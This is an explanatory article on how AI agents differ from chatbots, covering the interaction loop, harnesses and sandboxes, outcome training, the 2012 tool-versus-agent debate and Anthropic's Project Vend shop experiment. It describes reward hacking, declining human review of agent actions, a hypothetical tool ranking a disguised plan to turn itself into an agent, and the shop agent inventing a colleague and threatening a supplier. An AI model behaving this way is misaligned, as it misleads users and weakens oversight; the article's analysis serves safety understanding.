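# AI agents and chatbots: how acting in a loop changes the safety problem

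## What makes an AI system an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again, until it judges its task finished. A chatbot only replies to a person, who decides what to do with the reply. Most products of both kinds now run on large language models, programs that take in text and assign a probability to every word that could come next. Agents and chatbots can use the same model. They differ mostly in the software around the model, and partly in how developers train it.

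A chatbot asked to "book me a cheap flight to Oslo" answers with text. It may suggest flying on a Tuesday, name two airlines and explain how to set a fare alert, but no flight is booked unless the user books it. Before then, the user can ignore the advice or notice a mistake in it, such as an airline that stopped flying to Oslo last year.

An agent with the same request goes through a cycle:

1. Software puts the request into a text for the model, together with standing instructions and a list of tools (here a flight search, a web browser and a payment card).
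2. The model's output is a request for a flight search, with the dates and the destination filled in.
3. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model's next output, which now depends on those results, is a request to open the page with the cheapest fare.
5. That fare turns out to have sold out. The software adds the bad news to the text, and the model's next output is a search on another airline.
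6. Some rounds later the output is a payment, and the software makes it.
7. The model produces an ordinary message ("You fly on Thursday at 7.40") with no request for a tool. The software treats this as the end of the run and shows the message to the user.

Step 5 distinguishes an agent from a fixed script. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* gives nearly the same example, a holiday planner that finds the best flight is full. It quotes Salesforce scientist Silvio Savarese, who considers this ability to adapt essential to an agent.

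The repeated cycle is called the interaction loop. The environment is everything the agent can affect or observe, including the airline's website, the user's bank account, and the inbox that receives the ticket. A tool call is model output that software executes as an action. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run.

### The cycle in symbols

Four more terms make the contrast exact. The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including the seats left on every plane and the fare increase an airline has planned for midnight. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as one page of search results. The agent never sees the full state, so a seat still listed on that page may already be taken. An action is whatever the agent does next. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. In a language-model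 agent, the model is the policy.

A chatbot receives a request x and samples one reply y:

y ~ p(y | x)

An agent samples an action at every step t, and the probabilities depend on all observations o and actions a so far:

aₜ ~ p(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early demonstration of language models as agents, sets the problem up this way, as does *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026). The environment's next state depends on its current state and the action, sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the next observation comes from that new state, completing the cycle. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats training on single replies as the special case in which the run has length one.

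The second formula implies that an agent is harder to test than a chatbot. A tester can write a thousand prompts for a chatbot in advance and read the replies. But the text that an agent's model receives at step 20 does not exist until the first 19 steps have happened, because those steps help produce it. Retraining the model changes its actions, and therefore the situations it later faces.

One might object that a chatbot, too, writes its reply word by word, each word depending on the ones before. That is true, but nothing from outside enters between the words. Yao and colleagues drew the line in the same place: they counted a written "thought" as an action that lengthens the agent's text but leaves the environment alone and so brings back no observation. (A long conversation does let something in, because a person answers, and in that sense it is a loop as well.)

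Their experiment also gives some idea of how much observations help. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a small Wikipedia interface that let it search for a page, look up a phrase, or finish with an answer. They compared it with the same model reasoning from memory, and sorted samples of successes and failures on one set of questions by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with Wikipedia. But reasoning errors, including runs that kept repeating the same step, accounted for 47% of the failures with Wikipedia, against 16% without. Overall accuracy with Wikipedia was slightly lower on those questions (27.4% against 29.4%) and higher on a fact-checking test (60.9% against 56.3%). The model and its scores are long obsolete, but the experiment is still a useful example of how looking things up can remove one kind of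 error and leave room for another.

### The harness

The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, returns the results and sets the permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A language model produces only tokens, the word fragments that make up text. Codex sends the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the fields that a call must fill in. One tool is a shell, which runs commands on the user's computer. When the model outputs a shell command in the right format, Codex executes it, appends the result to the earlier text and queries the model again. Without the list of tools and the code that executes the calls, the same model would be a chatbot.

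The harness also manages the agent's memory. In Codex, each query to the model starts from nothing, so the harness sends the whole history every time, and that history grows with every tool call. A model has a context window, a maximum amount of text per query, and Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls in a single turn could fill it. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. This makes "all observations and actions so far" in the formula an idealisation, since the model receives only what the harness has kept. If the shorter version leaves out an old search result or an instruction from the user, that detail stops influencing the agent.

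The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, so the model's own output determines whether the work is treated as done. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* mentions a common additional stopping condition, a fixed limit on the number of rounds.

Codex sets permissions in two ways. It inserts a message into the model's input describing which folders the model may write to, whether it has network access and when it should ask the user, but the model's output may not conform to these instructions. It also runs shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted area whose limits hold whatever the model produces. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

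Neither form is the same as authority, meaning what the user or operator has allowed the agent to do. A payment card in the harness may work for any purchase, even if the user has agreed only to one cheap flight. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant whose user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have prevented this with a more reliable model, the company running the product with a compulsory approval step, the user by not handing over purchasing power, and the airline by requiring a human's consent.

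### Three kinds of training

Language models are first trained to predict the next word. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually follows. The text doesn't change in response to the model's output, and nobody scores replies or finished tasks at this stage. This training still gets a model a fair way towards being an agent. Yao and colleagues took PaLM-540B without training it further and put a few worked examples of people's reasoning and actions into its prompt. In a text game about household chores, one or two such examples were enough for it to beat, by 34 percentage points, systems that had learned from at least a thousand practice tasks.

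Training on human ratings usually comes next. People compare replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The language model is then trained to maximise the average of r(y), the predicted score for a whole reply y. This score measures how a reply looks to a rater, and no one checks whether the advice worked for the person who took it. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, has also largely dealt with one request and one reply at a time.

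Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, and developers can apply it to whole tasks. The model runs the whole loop many times, and a checker scores each run, for example by whether the program passed its tests or the booking went through. Training maximises the average of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R is the reward for an action in a given state and γ, a number just below one, makes later rewards count slightly less. Often every reward except the last is zero, as in the recent paper *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries*.

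*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) gives the agent a reward at the end of a run for completing the task. The simplest learning method then raises the probability of every action in a successful run, including actions that contributed nothing and actions that caused damage the checker does not detect. This makes reward hacking possible, where the agent earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

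A single final score also doesn't show when things went wrong. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, note that an agent that refuses a malicious instruction at once can score about the same as one that follows it for several steps and then stops. They had another model compare pairs of complete runs and pick the safer one, and they added an explicit safety check before actions. On a test with harmful tasks, the harm score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 0.18 to 0.09, while that of another, Phi-4, rose from 0.06 to 0.09, although Phi-4 also refused far fewer harmless tasks. Because the new scoring and the safety check were introduced together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

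### Degrees of agency

Researchers have not agreed on what separates agents from chatbots. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that researchers in his field have for decades viewed all AI systems as agents, some of them very simple. An older argument is about whether to build tools instead of agents. In most of the recent work, researchers have given up on drawing a sharp line and instead consider how agentic a system is.

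Shavit and colleagues define agenticness as the degree to which a system can adapt and achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses four characteristics: how much the user leaves unspecified, how directly the system affects the world without a human in between, how much it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on each of autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality.

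The lists overlap a good deal, but the OpenAI definition has no separate measure of consequences, which matters for safety. A program that can only transfer money has simple goals, a simple environment and no adaptability, but it can still empty an account. The other two schemes would capture that risk, but they differ on influence that passes through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because its replies can sway what people think and decide, and give the Go-playing program AlphaGo only a 1 because it affects nothing outside its game. A chatbot that works only through its readers would score near the bottom on Chan and colleagues' measure of directness.

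Four familiar kinds of product show how widely AI systems vary in how agentic they are. The columns below correspond roughly to underspecification, directness of impact, planning and autonomy. The placements are judgements rather than measurements.

| System | What the user leaves open | Effect with no person in between | Length of plan | When a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Very little: the user writes each query | Almost none | One step | After every query |
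| Chatbot with web search | Which queries to run and which pages to read | Very little: it reads pages but does not change them | A few searches | When the reply arrives |
| Coding agent | How to make a change to a program | Edits files and runs commands | Up to hundreds of tool calls | At approval prompts, or when the work is done |
| Always-on personal assistant | Which tasks to take on, as well as how | Signs in to websites and handles errands there | No fixed end | At approvals, for instance before a purchase |

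The table has no column for generality because generality does not increase with the other properties. A search engine, for example, takes queries on any subject, while a coding agent may be good for little besides programming.

A chatbot with web search is hard to classify. It chooses a query, reads the results and may choose another, so strictly it already runs a small loop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, excludes such chatbots because they mostly retrieve and summarise. To be included, a product must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer, meaning that it can change things there. Those thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but write access seems the right property to check.

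At the far end of the table, the user may not make a request at all. OpenAI's Dots, which reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026, take on continuing responsibilities. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the loop starts when the assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The assistant then checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, and that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval.

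### Four things that change

An agent tends to differ from a chatbot in four ways: it makes many choices in a row, it has power to act, its training may reward outcomes, and people review less of what it does. These differences often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others, and experiments and incidents with agents vary in which one causes the harm.

In a loop, each choice the agent makes becomes part of the text behind the next. If the agent takes the wrong date from a page in round 3, that date is still in the text in round 30, which is why Anthropic warns of compounding errors. The loop also gives the agent chances to recover, as with the sold-out fare. The amount of repetition varies widely. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds.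 By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when a user acts on their output, for example by running malicious code, whereas an agent can cause the harm directly. This removes a step at which the user could have prevented the harm. Most agent actions are mundane. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in one sample. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls, and Claude could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

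Training on outcomes is the change least tied to the loop. Developers can reward a chatbot for correctly answering a maths problem in one reply without tools, and the PaLM agent with its Wikipedia interface had no training on outcomes. But when such training covers whole tasks, it shapes everything the agent does to reach the result, even though the checker may assess only the result.

Human review shrinks because people get tired of it. A chatbot's reply has no effect until somebody reads it, but an agent that asks before every command can interrupt its user hundreds of times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study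 and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were working on other people's code, and may have cared less about it than they would have about their own. Users who approve fewer prompts can also still be paying attention. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. In August 2026, the company made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

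## The 2012 proposal to build tools instead of agents

One way to avoid the risks of AI agents is to have the computer work out what to do and show its answer to a person, who decides whether to do it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in May 2012 that even very advanced AI could work like this, and probably would. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small research group that expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to be an agent with goals, and worked on how to give it harmless ones. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique.

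### Google Maps as the model

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but he saw no overall quantity it was trying to maximise, so he saw no reason for it to trick him.

He then described tools and agents as two-step procedures. Let A be a possible action, P the quantity to maximise and D a fixed set of data. Both procedures start by finding the action that scores highest on P, given D:

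A* = argmax P(A, D)

They differ in what happens next.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate A* | Show the user A*, its likely intermediate results and other actions that score well |
| Agent | Calculate A* | Execute A* |

When programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which version of step 2 to write. A tool might still misread a question and rank a bad option first. But Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception in the display, since neither step is an instruction to make P high in the real world. People could also inspect the tool's reasoning and use the tool to test a goal safely before building an agent with that goal.

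He expected tools to be the default because nearly all the software he knew was already a tool or could run as one. For example, Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, could list its candidate answers with a score for each instead of speaking the top one. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting.

One objection was that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could take its existing data, D, as given and recommend collecting more. He also said that, over time, people could let it skip particular review steps once those had clearly proved reliable. Removing review steps this way is sensible engineering, but it also gradually turns the tool into an agent.

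Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thought Karnofsky was wrong that software by default makes suggestions instead of acting. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars change their fuel mix without suggesting it first, and factory robots simply move. People notice the software that shows them things because they don't see the rest operating.

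Yudkowsky also doubted that showing someone a plan would let them check it. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading it that the protein will fold as promised. (A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but that takes much longer than reading an answer.)

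His most lasting point is that step 2 of Karnofsky's schema looks like a print command, but some program has to choose what to tell the user. If it chooses whichever explanation leads to the best outcome by its own measure, it can choose a false one. Modern chatbots have a milder version of this problem, because training on human ratings optimises how they word their advice. Such a chatbot still leaves the acting to people, but it isn't the neutral display Karnofsky had in mind.

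### The reviewer as a bottleneck

Suppose the display is honest and the user competent. Checking still takes time, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push people to stop doing it. He starts from Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering about processes in which one step follows another. If human review takes a share h of the original time, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

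S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, S approaches 1/h but never exceeds it. If review takes half the time, improving the software can at most double output.

Take a job that needs an hour of computing and an hour of review:

| Speed-up of the software | Total time with review | Output against the start | Further gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 1 × | 2 × |
| 10 × | 66 minutes | 1.8 × | 11 × |
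| 100 × | 60.6 minutes | 1.98 × | 101 × |

Most of the economic argument is in the last column. While the software is slow, removing the reviewer doubles output, which may not be worth the risk. Once the software is a hundred times faster, the reviewer causes nearly all of the delay.

Branwen gives "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, as an example of what can follow. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later the human players mainly picked among moves the machine suggested. From about 2007, human review was slowing play down and making it worse, and games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

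Amdahl's law is a theorem, but applying it to AI requires assumptions. The law limits the speed of a single sequence of steps. A company that hires a second reviewer can double its output, though each job takes as long as before and the wage bill goes up. For many jobs an extra hour doesn't matter, and review can also get faster, for instance if people check a sample or if software points them to the doubtful parts.

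In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, distinguishes decisions that depend on speed from long-term strategy, which seems right. Speed often decides the outcome in missile defence and financial trading, so competitors will hand those decisions to machines. Drexler expects leaders to keep control of long-term strategy. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick from a short list by instinct.

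The cost of mistakes matters as much as speed. Dropping review pays when the saving c is larger than the added risk of a mistake, Δp, times the loss L that the mistake would cause:

c > Δp × L

Suppose a check costs $5 of somebody's time and prevents one serious mistake for every thousand times it is done. It is worth keeping if such a mistake would cost more than $5,000. But a company counts only the losses it has to pay for, so if its customers bear them, it may drop a check whose total benefit exceeds its cost. Liability law can make the company pay for those losses, and regulation can require the check. Drexler notes that in medical research, the law usually requires human oversight of experiments and treatments, so a faster system without it doesn't do what is required.

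Branwen allows for this. He lists regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once among the things that "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure will always be there. This forecast is modest and hard to disprove. By the inequality, the pressure is strongest where review catches little. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers let most of the dangerous ones through, while an automated check blocked most of them. The cost of human review is hard to justify when it misses that much, although the experiment's alternative was an automated check, not the absence of any check.

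Some developers may skip review even without competitive pressure. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues that many AI companies don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. He rejects the common view that they would all like to slow down but feel forced to race. He was talking about the pace of AI development in general, but the point also applies to agents. A rule that removes the competitive advantage of skipping review will do less to restrain a company that wants to skip it anyway.

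### Better answers through action

Branwen also claims that agents will give better answers than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at, compute and test will learn more than one that takes its data as given. This argument applies even if speed doesn't matter.

He offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decide to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves like a tool. The policies open to a tool are therefore a subset of those open to an agent, and the best choice from a larger set can't be worse than the best choice from a smaller one:

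max V(π) over agent policies ≥ max V(π) over tool policies

Here π is a policy and V is the chosen measure of performance. The inequality is a theorem, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers get whatever their training produces. Branwen himself adds the necessary condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The inequality also doesn't account for safety if V leaves out the harm an agent does while pursuing its task.

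Results on active learning, where a program picks its own examples, help show how large the advantage can be. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labelled "low" if it is below a hidden boundary and "high" if it is above, and a program has to find the boundary to within 0.001. If it receives labelled numbers at random, it needs about a thousand. If it can choose, it can check 0.5, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on, which takes only ten examples because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For a permitted error ε, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε). Real problems are rarely this tidy, so the gain elsewhere has to be measured.

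For some skills, there may be no useful data until the system acts. Branwen describes a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so the system has to try its best guess, see how it fails and try again. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which took it into positions the human games never reached.

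These examples establish less than the essay's title suggests, because they rely on a very broad meaning of "action". Branwen counts a neural network's choices of which part of an image to examine and how long to keep computing, neither of which changes anything outside the computer. A chatbot that picks its own web searches gets much of the benefit of choosing where to look, but it can't send an email or spend money. AlphaGo practised in a simulated game, and the finished program could display its top moves with their scores, as Karnofsky wanted.

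So the intelligence argument is strong for letting AI systems read and practise, and weaker for letting them change things. The two can't be separated when the only way to find something out is to act. A programmer often can't tell whether a repair works without running the program, and a buyer can't learn a supplier's price without asking. A sandbox helps with testing the program, but the buyer has to ask the real supplier.

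### A tool that recommends an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues that a tool might propose turning itself into an agent. He imagines a tool whose job is to find the best realistic plan for some goal, using the resources of the person in charge. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and works fast, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan may not be worded that way. The conversion might be a side effect, or the plan might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

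One commenter doubted that a single-minded system would be sneaky. Asked for the most efficient way to cure cancer, it might well answer "remove my restrictions", but it would have no reason to hide this. The reply compares two versions of the same plan, A labelled "make me an agent" and B labelled "how to give everyone a hug and a pony". If the tool ranks plans by their chance of success, it will predict that people would stop A and let B through, so it will rank B higher without any intention to deceive.

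Others objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. The answer was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the suggesting, and the plan can still include creating an agent. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't send anyone to Timbuktu. But Google's engineers restricted the program to routes. A general planner is useful because it considers options that nobody listed in advance, and nobody in the discussion had a method for excluding only the dangerous ones.

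Several commenters thought the categories were too vague to support any conclusion, and argued over whether a robot vacuum cleaner was an agent. Armstrong conceded that the terms become unclear for systems between the two extremes. He wrote that he could construct a toy case in which a tool's top plan was to become an agent, but that working out how far this applied to real systems was a much longer project.

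His argument is certain only in saying that the tool will put "run this software as an agent" first if that plan is on its list and scores highest. The claim that this plan would score highest for most goals is a forecast, and it assumes that the tool searches widely, includes itself among the available resources, and ranks plans by success alone. In a mild version that is already easy to imagine, someone who asks a chatbot for the best way to sort 10,000 old emails may be told to let an agent do it, and that may be good advice.

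The indirect route, in which people do whatever the tool recommends, doesn't require a clever plan either. Branwen doubts that even Google Maps is a pure tool. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, Google collects data on the new traffic, and the company presumably tests different versions to increase use. YouTube is his clearer example. Viewers still did all the clicking after the site replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning on the later effects of its recommendations. But a researcher who led the work called the new system the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, because it could "lead the users toward a different state".

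### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler accepts that people will want AI to do things as well as describe them, but denies that this requires a general agent. His alternative is "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text, designing a part or driving a car. Some would be agents with limited tasks. When a new need comes up, another service develops a system to meet it, so the collection can become as general as any single agent.

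Drexler takes curing cancer as an example, since writers on AI risk had used it to show how a general agent might go wrong, for instance by stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. He breaks the work into modelling biological systems, running experiments, allocating money, reviewing proposals and treating patients. Different systems would help with each, and doctors, regulators and patients would keep the roles they have now. Developers could test each component separately, and could have independent systems check one another's proposals for faults. He concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value".

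That conclusion is a forecast about development effort, and large language models have made it less convincing. Drexler expected breadth to come from combining many specialised systems, and he argued that packing all those abilities into one agent would make development harder. Language models acquire a wide range of abilities together from the same body of text, so a company can turn one model into a travel assistant, a translator or a programmer by changing its instructions and tools. This removes much of the extra effort that was supposed to discourage developers from building general agents, but it doesn't make those agents safer.

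A person or a program also has to connect the services. Most paid work is a chain of decisions, each depending on the last, and even a small shop has to keep its stock, prices and customer messages consistent for months. If a person connects the services, that person becomes the bottleneck Branwen described. If software does it, that software is running an interaction loop over the whole job, and something close to a general agent is now directing the bounded services.

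Drexler anticipated much of this. He wrote that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and that people would probably build general agents unless something actively prevented it. His weaker claim, that splitting up a task gives people more places to test and limit the system, is better supported. Developers can still do this when every part uses the same model, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, which makes them poor checks on each other.

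### How the forecasts turned out

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the dangers of advanced AI, as he announced in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. Reinforcement learning had made it look easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Together with deep learning, it had also made the inner workings of AI much harder to inspect than he had assumed. In 2012 he had thought both developments possible but unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since proposed a non-agentic design.

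For a few years after that, the 2012 forecast held up better than its author's own criticism had suggested. The first general-purpose AI systems that large numbers of people used were chatbots, which wrote answers and left the reader to act on them. Developers then put the same kind of model into a loop, and by 2025 they were selling agents for programming and office work.

People also appear to be delegating more, though the increase has been uneven. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 sorted samples of conversations with Claude by how people were using it. The share in which the user handed over a complete task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use followed a pattern of automation. In the next edition, from January 2026, automation on the consumer product had fallen from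 49% to 45%. These numbers measure willingness to hand over work, which isn't quite the same as use of agents, since a request to write a letter to a landlord counts as delegation even if the user reads the letter and never sends it.

Personal agents are more direct evidence. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Some of those accounts may be unused, so the number is better evidence of interest than of reliance. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 on its more expensive plans, before opening them to Plus subscribers.

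Branwen's prediction about what people would want has held up well. Customers like these products for the reason he gave, that people would rather have the refund than good advice on how to claim it. The figures don't show whether acting also makes a system more intelligent, as he claimed, because people might choose agents purely for convenience. Users still review actions where mistakes are expensive. Dots, for example, still need the user's approval for a Wallet purchase, much as Google Maps leaves the choice of route to the driver.

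## A shop run by a language model

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic called the agent Claudius and ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging app. It could email only Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler and restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window.

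The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which staff began ordering after one employee asked for a cube as a joke. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

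It also gave discount codes to many of the people who asked. One employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

The agent did some of the work well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone wanted a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and it turned down orders for sensitive items. Most of its mistakes were simple. If someone had asked the same model in a chat window whether a shop should sell below cost, it would presumably have answered no.

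On 31 March the agent referred to a conversation with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee it had invented. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. On the morning of 1 April, it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended after the agent's notes recorded an invented meeting with Anthropic's security team, which explained everything as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

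### Why a business plan would not have been enough

A chatbot could have written a sensible plan for the shop in one reply, but much of the information the plan needed was not yet known. Nobody could have predicted the demand for tungsten cubes before the first employee asked for one, and a shopkeeper learns how many people will pay $3 for a drink by offering it at that price.

Other people also react to what the shop does. Once the staff saw that asking for a discount worked, they had good reason to ask again. Conditions also change for reasons outside the shop, such as a supplier closing or the weather changing. Somebody has to check results too, because an order can arrive late or a product can go unsold.

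Seeing a result helps an agent only if it changes the agent's next action. The shop sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. A customer pointed this out to the agent, but it kept selling the drink for $3.

### Ten steps with three options each

A small calculation shows how much feedback can be worth. Suppose a job has ten steps, each step has three options, and only one option is right. A worker who knows nothing about the options and must write the whole plan in advance succeeds with probability

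(1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049

Now suppose the worker finds out after every try whether it was right, and can try again. At each step there will be zero, one or two wrong tries, all equally likely, which makes one on average. For the whole job:

expected wrong tries = 10 × (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 10

most possible wrong tries = 10 × 2 = 20

Getting feedback after each step matters, because a worker who submitted complete plans and learned only whether the whole plan had worked would need 29,525 attempts on average.

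Real workers know something about their jobs, so the contrast is less extreme. If the worker's first guess is right 90% of the time, and the other two options are equally likely when it is wrong, a plan written in advance succeeds about 35% of the time. With feedback, the worker always finishes, after an average of 1.5 wrong tries.

Those wrong tries make the loop valuable, but they also make it risky because they are real actions. A written plan does no damage until somebody carries it out. A programmer's wrong try may be a failed test that wastes a few seconds, while a shopkeeper's may be buying a crate of metal cubes. If each wrong try has a 1% chance of doing serious damage, the worker who starts with no knowledge has about a 9.5% chance of causing it at least once during the job.

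The calculation assumes that the worker can recover from a wrong try. If any wrong try ends the job, the worker has to get all ten steps right the first time, and the chance of success falls back to 1 in 59,049. Feedback from reading is safer when it is available. Looking up the price of tungsten takes almost no effort, but by the time the worker discovers it from the accounts, the shop has lost its profit.

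### Checks, a manager and some onions

Anthropic made that kind of checking compulsory in the second phase. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had a customer database, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay for purchases itself, so a human had to be involved in each one.

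Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research both price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

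A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

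Customers could still talk the shop into bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. After an employee reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Reporters there got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

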